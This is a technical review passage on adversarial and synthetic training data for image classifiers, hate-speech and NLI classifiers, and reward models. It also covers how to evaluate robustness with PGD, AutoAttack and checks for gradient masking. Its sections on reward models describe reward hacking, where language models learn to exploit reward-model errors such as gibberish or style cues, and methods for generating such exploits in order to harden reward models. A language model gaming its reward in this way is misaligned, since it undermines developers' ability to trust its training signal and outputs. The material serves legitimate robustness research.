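1. Rank the real training images by the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, and select the lowest.
2. Caption these images and have a language model write slight variations, such as the same cat on a different chair.
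3. Generate images from the captions and discard likely outliers.
4. Train the classifier on the real images and the new synthetic ones.

The method finds outliers by measuring how much each image's pixel gradients vary across three saved versions of the classifier, and it discards the images in each class whose gradients vary least. Each iteration replaces the old synthetic images instead of adding to a cache, so the schedule is closer to online than that of deliberate practice.

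Averaged over six datasets, accuracy was 85.2% with real images alone, 85.9% with a fixed set of synthetic images and 87.0% with GenDataAgent. Selecting hard images contributed about 0.5 points of the 1.1-point gain over the fixed set, and the varied captions and the outlier filter contributed about 0.3 each. These differences are small and come from single runs, but in a check with three runs on four of the datasets, GenDataAgent had the higher average on all four.

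On CUB, a set of bird photographs, adding more fixed synthetic images lowered accuracy from 83.1% with one per real image to 78.4% with ten. GenDataAgent also generated ten synthetic images per real image in total, but it spread them over 20 iterations, used only half as many synthetic images as real ones at a time, and reached 84.5%. The schedule may not fully explain the difference, because real images made up two thirds of GenDataAgent's training data in each iteration, compared with one eleventh for the larger fixed set.

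### Whether repeated feedback helps

A single round of feedback seems to provide most of the benefit. In the deliberate practice experiments on ImageNet, one guided round raised accuracy by six points at 1.3 million images. Another 18 rounds and ten times as many images added only one point. The fixed number of training steps may have limited the later rounds, since the classifier had less time to learn from each image.

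In a more direct comparison on depth estimation, Yeo and colleagues tested eight rounds of learning prompts, generating images and fine-tuning against one round that used the same total number of prompts and images. The first of the eight rounds helped most, and the final results were about the same, so the researchers used a single round in their main experiments.

The argument for repeating the feedback is that which images the classifier finds difficult changes during training. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tracked images that the classifier got wrong when they were added, and found that it had made fewer errors on the same images earlier in training. This is a good reason to refresh the feedback occasionally, but the results do not justify running many rounds by default.

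### Wrong labels, lost variety and slow sampling

Guidance can cause label drift. With the ordinary loss as the target, Yeo and colleagues found that their method sometimes drew an elephant next to the giraffe it was meant to preserve. They switched to entropy for the wildlife photographs. A classifier with three classes shows why this helps. Suppose an image labelled "giraffe" gets these predictions:

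| Prediction (giraffe, elephant, zebra) | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Loss guidance steers sampling towards the second image, which may well show an elephant, while entropy guidance steers it towards the first. This may also be why entropy beat loss on ImageNet-LT, although those experiments did not check the labels. Li and colleagues found that the probability of the correct label worked at least as well as entropy, but they used it to rank real images, whose labels do not change during selection.

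A high-entropy image may not match its label, because the classifier is also uncertain about images that resemble nothing, so the entropy weight ω has to be moderate. On NICO++, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.2% as ω increased from 0.01 to 0.03, then fell to 42.1% at 0.05. On ImageNet-100, deliberate practice peaked at 0.05. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues saw the same decline when they generated a large pool and kept only the images with the highest entropy, and they suspect that harmful outliers caused it.

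Strong guidance also reduces image variety. On ImageNet-LT, entropy guidance lowered coverage, a measure of variety, from 0.722 to 0.614 but gave the best accuracy. The hardness score gave the best coverage and the worst overall accuracy. Measures of variety are therefore a poor substitute for training and testing a classifier. Accuracy also depends on the choice of diffusion model. Without feedback, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 59.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and the newer XL version gave 52.8%. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues attribute the drop to XL's less varied images.

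Sampling is the slowest step. In the 2023 study, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues measured 3.8 seconds per image without guidance and 21.9 seconds with it, even though they applied the classifier's gradient at only 6 of the 30 steps. At those speeds, generating 1.3 million images on one graphics card takes about 1,400 hours without guidance and 7,900 hours with it. Guided sampling took only 1.82 times as long as ordinary sampling for deliberate practice, which used newer hardware and a different diffusion model.

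Selecting from a pool avoids computing the classifier's gradients but wastes images. If guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, selecting from unguided images is faster only when the developer keeps more than 55% of the pool. Keeping one image in 18 takes about ten times as long per useful image as guidance. A developer can reduce the waste by reusing a pool, and Li and colleagues propose an offline mode in which the classifier selects from images generated in advance.

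Learning a prompt takes extra computation up front, but generating from the finished prompt takes no more than ordinary sampling. Each update needs gradients through the whole denoising process, so Yeo and colleagues used only five denoising steps while training the prompts. They ran between 1,000 and 10,000 updates for the animal experiments.

### Ordinary diffusion images in PGD adversarial training

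More commonly, the generator gets no feedback from the classifier. As in Rob-GAN, it only supplies extra training images, and PGD makes them difficult. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. In their runs with a million generated images, each epoch used 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. They chose the million from a pool of five million by keeping the 20% of each class that scored highest under an ordinary classifier. This selection favours clear examples with reliable labels over hard ones.

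With this set, a medium-sized network had 91.1% clean accuracy and 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. With 50 million images it reached 92.3% and 67.2%. The second run was also four times as long and used larger batches, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model as a teacher. During training on PGD examples, an extra loss pulls the classifier's internal features towards those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. The results below are for one ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255.

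| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| With diffusion images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| With the diffusion model's features | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The generated images added about five points of robustness, and the features added about two with or without the images. Neither addition targets the classifier's weaknesses.

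Feedback may matter less here because PGD already makes every image difficult for the current classifier. This would fit the finding in *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data* (Bayat and Rish, 2024) that adversarial training benefits significantly from synthesised data while standard training does not. However, standard training does benefit in some cases. Ordinary diffusion images helped a great deal on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, where real images were scarce.

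Feedback from the classifier could still help PGD training. Huang and colleagues point to evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and they doubt that image quality is the main reason these images help. Guidance can change the viewpoint or the background, which PGD can't do because it only changes an image's pixels within the budget. A fair test would train one classifier on guided images and another on the same number of unguided images, with the same PGD training for both, then compare them under AutoAttack and on rare natural inputs.

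## Text classifiers and reward models

An image synthesiser can learn from the classifier's gradient because a small change in its weights causes a small change in the pixels, and so in the loss. This doesn't hold for text, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list. Suppose a synthesiser gives "good" a probability of 0.52 and "fine" 0.48, and outputs the likelier word. Moving the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49 leaves the sentence unchanged, so the classifier's loss doesn't change. The gradient is zero until "fine" becomes the likelier word and replaces "good".

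The classifier still has its own gradients. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and PGD can use the gradients to shift those numbers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses such shifts in training. But a shifted embedding usually doesn't match any real token, so nobody could enter it as text.

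Text also has no obvious equivalent of a safe perturbation budget, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, give an example from BERT-Attack, which automatically replaces words with plausible substitutes. It changed a true statement that a military unit was "partly recruited from Brussels" into a claim that the unit was not made up of volunteers, which the accompanying passage contradicts.

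Developers can still aim a synthesiser at a classifier's mistakes. They can guide it with the classifier's scores as it generates text, have it imitate human-written attacks, or train it with reinforcement learning.

### Steering a language model with a frozen classifier

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated training data for hate-speech classifiers. These classifiers often flag harmless statements that mention a minority group and miss hostile ones that contain no slurs. The synthesiser was GPT-3, a large language model, and the target was a classifier called HateBERT. Both stayed frozen, and the classifier's scores influenced only the choice of words:

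1. Give GPT-3 five example sentences about one group, either all hostile or all harmless.
2. Have it propose next tokens for each of several unfinished sentences.
3. Use HateBERT to score each extended sentence for the opposite class: harmless if the examples were hostile, and hostile if they were harmless.
4. Keep the ten extensions with the best combined score and repeat, up to 30 tokens.

The combined score for a next token w is

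$$0.5\log p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid \text{text so far}) + 0.5\log p_{\text{CLF}}(\text{wrong class}\mid \text{text so far},\, w)$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. HateBERT gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1 after the first word and 0.5 after the second. The scores are −1.41 and −0.95, so the second word ranks higher even though GPT-3 gives it a lower probability.

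The label comes from the prompt, so a sentence that continues hostile examples counts as hostile. This invites label drift. Steering a hostile prompt towards "harmless" may produce a sentence that really is harmless, in which case HateBERT is right and the label is wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people check two samples:

| Statements whose label people confirmed | Guided by HateBERT | Unguided |
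|---|---|---|
| 125 shared prompts, hostile | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| 125 shared prompts, harmless | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| 8,960 random statements, hostile | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| 8,960 random statements, harmless | 93.2% | 90.0% |

The two samples differ on whether guidance makes the hostile labels worse. People rejected 60% of the "hostile" labels on guided statements in the first sample and 33% in the second. The first sample is the fairer comparison because both methods used the same prompts, but it included only 62 hostile prompts. The second gives a better estimate of the dataset's overall quality. Guidance did make the statements harder to classify, raising the share that HateBERT misclassified from 16.8% to 26.4% in the first sample.

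Hartvigsen and colleagues ran one round, fine-tuning HateBERT on the generated statements. They measured AUC, the chance that a random hostile statement scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The guided and unguided training sets were the same size, and the last column gives results for the two combined.

| Test data | Before | Guided | Unguided | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
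| Human-written, SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Human-written, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Human-written, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Synthetic, labels checked by people | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training on the generated data clearly improved performance on human-written text, but there is little sign that the guidance helped. Averaged over the three human-written sets, HateBERT's AUC was 0.60 with guided data and 0.62 with unguided data, while a second classifier, based on RoBERTa, scored 0.62 and 0.60. Guidance mattered most on guided test statements, where HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.44 to 1.00 with guided training data and to 0.80 with unguided data. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not steer GPT-3 against the retrained HateBERT, so the near-perfect score applies only to attacks on the original version.

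### Imitating attacks that people have written

Sinha and colleagues observe that human attackers make much larger edits than automated word-swapping methods, and learn from each other's successes. Their main test uses Adversarial NLI, a dataset in which people read a passage and write a statement that a classifier misjudges. The classifier has to decide whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first round has 16,946 training examples, which people wrote to fool a frozen BERT-Large classifier.

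The synthesiser is T5, a language model about as good at this task as BERT-Large, so any gain should not come from a more capable model. BERT-Large takes no part in T5's training. In the simpler version, direct imitation, T5 receives a passage and a label and learns to reproduce the statement a person wrote for them. The second version, ICE, controls the label more closely:

1. Train T5 to reproduce the human-written statements and to predict their labels.
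2. Freeze T5 and train a small linear classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Freeze the small classifier and generate new statements one token at a time. For each token, adjust T5 for ten gradient steps so that the small classifier predicts the intended label and the text stays close to a human attack.

The last step can use gradients because they run from the small classifier into T5's activations without passing through a choice of word. Most of the results recombine phrases from existing attacks. Sinha and colleagues labelled 100 examples from each method themselves and found that the intended label was correct for 78% of ICE's statements, 39% of direct imitation's, and 51% of those from TextFooler, another word-swapping method.

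They then fine-tuned BERT-Large once on each set of synthetic attacks. The training data did not include the human attacks from rounds 2 and 3. SNLI and MNLI are ordinary test sets for the same task.

| Training data | Human attacks, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round-1 human attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 82% | 77% |
| The same, plus TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 13% | 7% |
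| The same, plus direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 74% | 69% |
| The same, plus ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 75% | 66% |

Guessing among three possible answers would score about 33%, so training on the synthetic attacks raised accuracy on later human attacks from roughly chance to 39–43%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 7 to 11 points. TextFooler's 7% on MNLI is so far below chance that something other than weak attacks, perhaps mismatched labels, may have distorted that comparison.

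Direct imitation helped even though most of its labels were wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude that label accuracy does not predict which attack method will be most useful. Three methods are too few to establish this, and ICE, which had twice as many correct labels, did better than direct imitation in two of the three rounds.

Before the final retraining, correctly labelled ICE attacks fooled the classifier 88% of the time. Sinha and colleagues judge success by how the retrained classifier handles later human attacks, rather than by its accuracy on the synthetic ones. That is a more useful test, but people wrote those attacks against other classifiers, and nobody attacked the retrained one. The gains were also much smaller on a hate-speech task, where ICE raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on two later rounds, with standard errors of about 0.02.

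The method needs a fair number of human attacks to imitate. With 500 attacks, direct imitation gave a round-2 accuracy of 30.8%, below the 32.5% achieved without synthetic data. With 1,024, accuracy was 36.5%.

### Why a reward model's errors matter

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually with the loss

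$$L=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here R is the score, x the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model overrates a kind of bad answer, this training makes the language model more likely to write it, which is known as reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues therefore describe the language model as an adversary of the reward model. A reward model used this way faces something close to a deliberate attack in every training run, whereas an image classifier may never face one.

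In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Language models trained on competition mathematics reached scores above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Changes in style accounted for 43% of the rise in score.

### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a synthesiser to find such answers before the language model does. The synthesiser is also a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trains against two frozen reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂ that serves as a check.

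Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each finished answer, so no gradient has to pass through the words. The synthesiser writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward r is higher than the average of the other three:

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(r_i-\bar r_{\text{others}}\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log \pi_\phi(y_i\mid x)$$

π is the probability that the synthesiser, with weights φ, writes the answer y. The reward is

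$$r=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T(x)\\ R_1-25 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12. (The paper subtracts a constant C and sets it to −25, which would reward failed attacks. The version here matches its description of a penalty.)

With λ = 10 and T(x) = 0, gibberish that scores 1 from the target model and −2 from the second model earns a reward of 21. A good answer that scores 2 from both earns −18, and a poor answer that scores −1 from the target and −2 from the second earns −26. Only the gibberish earns a positive reward, because the target scores it above 0 and the second model scores it below 0.

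After training, Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers that beat T(x) and produce disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. They pair each with an ordinary answer, which they label as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. This is the offline schedule with a growing store. They stop after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeds.

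### Testing whether the answers are really bad

No person labels the answers. The labels depend on the assumption that an answer is bad if the target model gives it a high score and the second model gives it a very low one.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested this using a third, larger reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement between the two smaller models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the synthesiser's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of poor quality only when it is large. The larger model is also an imperfect judge, since the same method fooled it and two other well-known reward models in a separate experiment.

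That experiment used people and two language models as judges. An attack succeeded if the judge rated the ordinary answer as better but the target reward model gave a higher score to the synthesiser's answer.

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

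The human judgements, on 50 pairs per method, support the assumption well for Skywork and fairly well for the two Nemotron models, though about one pair in five would still have a doubtful label for the latter. Skywork overrated answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated answers without punctuation. These differences make a second model useful as a check, but, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method will miss a bad answer that both models overrate.

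The attack also depends on weighting the second model heavily. With the stand-in judge, giving both models equal weight reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

### What the retrained reward model gained

After two rounds, the attack that had succeeded on at least 93% of prompts in the stand-in setting no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, barely changed, from 83.29% to 83.99%. It rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions and fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary ones. RewardBench is not a fully independent test here, because Bukharin and colleagues also used it to choose which saved version of each reward model to keep.

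The better evidence comes from using the reward model to train a language model, where quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before reward hacking set in. In the stand-in setting, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is more room for error in deciding when to stop. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the synthesiser's answers were too alike. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

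Tamber and colleagues point out that this work did not test the reward models against standard text attacks. In their own experiments, training on one kind of attack often protected poorly against others. Combining word swaps, character edits, inserted sentences and embedding shifts protected better and also reduced reward hacking.

### Repeated rounds and continuous co-training

For text classifiers, some evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. Their classifier detects machine-written text, and their attacker learns which words to replace. Labels are less of a problem here, because a machine-written text with a few words swapped still counts as machine-written. They co-train the two, updating the attacker and then the detector at every step. Of the defences they tested that use a fixed training set with adversarial examples added, the strongest was CERT-ED.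 The table gives the success rates of attacks on each detector:

| Detector | Attacker from the co-training method | Average across all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| CERT-ED | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| Co-training | 46.1% | 5.5% |

Co-training clearly did better, but the schedule may not explain the whole difference. The two defences also create their training examples differently, and only the co-trained detector had trained against the attacker in the first column. Repeated rounds would refresh the fixed set and might narrow the gap.

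*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) alternates between training a synthesiser and training a reward model, switching every five gradient steps. The synthesiser inserts errors into correct mathematical solutions, and a rule-based program compares each altered step with the reference solution to decide whether it is wrong. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the synthesiser.

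One test measured how well language models solved problems when the reward model helped to choose each step. The reported average gain over the strongest reward model trained without an adversary is 3.4 points, although a plain average of the listed scores gives 2.3. The gain depended on two stabilisers, a bonus for varied output and an optimiser that uses the previous gradient to damp cycling. With one of the language models, accuracy on three benchmarks was 91.0%, 73.0% and 90.0% with both stabilisers, and 83.6%, 67.2% and 82.8% with neither. Co-training without the stabilisers did worse on all three benchmarks than the non-adversarial baseline, which scored 91.0%, 68.3% and 84.7%.

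A developer can also leave out the separate synthesiser and update the reward model while the language model trains against it. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model trained against a fixed reward model reached 58% on a mathematics test, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its reward rose towards the maximum. A language model trained with a reward model that updated alongside it avoided this collapse and finished at 58.05%, about the same as the first model's peak.

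Two other studies favour co-training but don't settle which training schedule is better. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports 17.8% more diverse attacks from co-training than from attacking a fixed defender, but its defender is a chat model, not a classifier. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a co-trained detector of machine-written text reached 99.5% accuracy in a 32-shot test, where labelled examples are scarce, compared with 86.1% for a plain classifier. In the 64-shot test, the two were almost level, at 99.8% and 99.4%.

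Co-training may also lead the language model and the reward model to settle together on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to notice, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so a fall in accuracy would expose this. Developers who train models to write essays or give advice would need people to compare the responses.

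## Checking whether the retrained classifier is more robust

An attack that succeeds proves that a classifier has a weakness, but an attack that fails may simply be a weak attack. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure. Developers can get closer to the truth by running several tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What a good result helps to rule out |
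|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Retraining has damaged the classifier on ordinary inputs |
| 2. The old synthesiser | A bug in the retraining; this is a sanity check only |
| 3. A new synthesiser trained against the retrained classifier | The classifier has learned only the old synthesiser's habits |
| 4. PGD with many steps and restarts | Weaknesses that a per-input gradient search finds easily |
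| 5. AutoAttack | PGD failed because of its step size or its loss |
| 6. Transferred and gradient-free attacks | The classifier looks robust only because its gradients mislead attacks |
| 7. Real images from new conditions, if accuracy was the aim | The gains apply only to synthetic images |

### Clean accuracy and the two synthesisers

Clean accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the accuracy the same network reaches with ordinary training. As Bunzel points out, a robust classifier that gets 84% of clean images right may have lost 2 points of accuracy or 10 by being made robust.

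High clean accuracy is no evidence of robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step training methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM training gave the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, but 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust method had 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Testing the retrained classifier against the old synthesiser can reveal a bug, such as a training run that never loaded the stored examples. Passing this test is weak evidence of robustness, because a retrained classifier often resists the old attack but fails against a new one.

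The new synthesiser has to be strong. Wang and Yu trained several synthesisers against their finished CIFAR-10 classifier, which started at 91.08% accuracy. A wide image network reduced this to 53.68%, but a narrow one reduced it only to 74.66%, a label-only one to 81.46% and a noise-only one to 85.91%. A developer who tested with only the noise-only synthesiser would have thought the classifier was almost immune.

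### Running PGD properly

PGD's budget and step size matter as much as its number of steps. With a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.003, a pixel needs 11 steps to get from its original value to the edge of the budget and 21 to get from one edge to the other. A five-step attack with this step size would never use the full budget.

Restarting PGD helps only if the restarts begin at different points. Jiang and colleagues started PGD within 0.0001 of the original image, so restarting from there would mostly repeat the same search. Starting points should cover the whole range of allowed perturbations, and an image should count as misclassified if any restart succeeds.

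More steps do not always make PGD a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes and found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps. They attribute PGD's weakness partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss.

Cross-entropy is a problematic loss for PGD because its gradient depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Suppose the three highest scores are 10 for the correct class, 8 for its nearest rival and 3 for the next class. The correct class has a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient on its score has size 0.12. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but the probability now rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even though the classifier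 is no more robust than before.

Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −2/7, or about −0.29, both before and after the multiplication. The attack is designed to raise DLR above zero, where the classifier is wrong.

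One published CIFAR-10 classifier had this problem, with gradients that were zero for almost every pixel. It kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack using cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% under one using a version of the DLR loss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
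- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, also with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** uses random search and the classifier's scores, but no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic classifiers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. The 13 are about a quarter of the classifiers, although *Auto-ART* (2026) describes overestimates of more than 10 points in most cases. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was within 0.03 points of the figure from an attack that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

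Combining the attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. One classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR version. The DLR version was the most reliable, never more than 12 points short of the best attack.

A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is normal. For eleven robust ImageNet classifiers listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. Gaps this small can still change a ranking. One classifier was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%).

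Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack, but they may lower accuracy only slightly further. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists eight classifiers for which a newer attack lowered accuracy by a further 0.06 to 0.46 points. Classifiers that use random numbers when they run, such as the Bayesian network of Bender and colleagues, need a modified test. For these, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step.

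The RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, an attack designed for a specific defence of this kind often breaks it. Developers can also use the RobustBench software to download robust classifiers as baselines and as sources of transferred attacks. The software's introductory example loads only 50 test images, which is enough to check that the code runs, but a measured accuracy of 60% on 50 images could easily be off by 14 points.

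### Signs of gradient masking

The vanishing gradient described above is one form of gradient masking. Jiang and colleagues checked their classifiers for five warning signs taken from earlier work:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random changes find mistakes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
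- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that succeeds less often than a black-box one is not working properly. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class, so if an attack still fails, its search must be poor.

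One CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's tests shows the second sign. The three gradient-based attacks left its accuracy at 79.28%, 39.99% and 32.34%, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left it at 20.44%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

A small gap of this kind is less alarming. On MNIST, Square Attack also did slightly better than the gradient attacks against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving 88.56% accuracy where the gradient attacks left 90.57%. The accuracy reported for that network was only about a point too high.

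Transferred attacks also avoid the problem of misleading gradients, but their strength depends heavily on the source network. When Jiang and colleagues attacked a classifier trained with their gradient synthesiser, its accuracy was 86.87% on examples made with an ordinary network and 69.95% on examples made with a PGD-trained network. The source should therefore be a robust network, preferably one trained in the same way as the target. Their transfer results need some caution, because the classifier trained with the two-step synthesiser scored 87.10% under one transferred attack, while a separate table gives its clean accuracy as 75.36%. The two tables probably describe different networks.

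They also tried 100,000 random changes on each test image. The classifier trained with the gradient synthesiser kept 82.67% accuracy, compared with 47.72% under 100-step PGD. Random search should be a much weaker attack than PGD when gradients are useful.

### Testing on natural images

If the aim was better accuracy on rare natural inputs, the most important test is accuracy on real images of that kind, ideally from places or conditions absent from the training data. AutoAttack can't replace this test, because a classifier can resist tiny pixel changes and still misclassify images taken in fog.

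There are few rare images to test on, so chance can easily produce an apparent gain. It helps to run the old and new classifiers on the same images and count the answers that changed. Suppose accuracy on 100 images rises from 40% to 50%. If retraining corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 5 new ones, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it corrected 30 and introduced 20, the net gain is the same but the figure is about 20%, so the evidence is much weaker.

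### Why two image-only synthesisers gave opposite results

The image-only synthesisers in the two studies of online training gave very different results on CIFAR-10. The classifier trained by Jiang and colleagues kept 0.01% accuracy under PGD, while Wang and Yu's kept 44.28%. The studies differ in many ways:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.53% | 91.08% |
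| Perturbation budget | 0.031 | 8/256, or 0.03125 |
| Synthesiser steps per batch | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient penalty | None | Weight of 0.01 |
| Classifier's training images | Altered only | Clean and altered |
| Classifier | 34-layer wide ResNet | Much narrower ResNet |
| Synthesiser | Works at full resolution | Shrinks the image, then enlarges it |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | About 256 epochs |
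| PGD test | 20 steps of about a tenth of the budget | 10 steps of a quarter of the budget |
| Result reported | Worst of five runs | One figure per experiment |

The extra attack steps are unlikely to explain a 44-point gap, since going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network by only about four points. Classifier size doesn't explain the gap well either, because Wang and Yu's wider network did slightly better than their narrow one, at 49.55%.

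The synthesiser's training is a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues trained their classifier only on altered images, yet its clean accuracy was almost that of an ordinary network, which suggests that the alterations were too weak to teach it much. Five synthesiser steps per batch and the gradient penalty are both meant to prevent this.

The budget also needs checking. Wang and Yu scale pixels from −1 to 1, but they do not say whether their CIFAR-10 budget of 8/256 applies to the scaled pixels. If it does, their attack was half as large as the one Jiang and colleagues used.

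Wang and Yu's 44.28% accuracy under white-box PGD shows none of the obvious signs of gradient masking. White-box PGD lowered accuracy more than one-step FGSM, which left it at 72.81%, and more than transferred PGD attacks, the strongest of which left it at 66.74%. But the absence of these signs does not confirm the figure. Croce and Hein tested a classifier with 91.51% clean accuracy that kept 56.64% under APGD with cross-entropy and 61.30% under Square Attack. The black-box attack was again the weaker one, yet AutoAttack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 34.22%.

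Wang and Yu's code is public, so the first step towards settling the disagreement is to run AutoAttack on their classifier, with the budget measured on pixels from 0 to 1. If accuracy falls close to zero, the two studies agree. If it stays near 44%, the next step is to train the same classifier and synthesiser in four ways, with one or five synthesiser steps and with or without the penalty. Each version needs several runs, because Jiang and colleagues found that training with an image-only synthesiser was unstable. Two further versions could compare training on altered images alone with training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images.

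### A warning from adversarial interpolation training

The highest figures that Jiang and colleagues report come from adding their gradient synthesiser to adversarial interpolation training. They also retrained the original method, which uses a one-step attack:

| Attack | Original method, retrained | With the gradient synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.43% | 91.65% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 75.33% | 80.87% |
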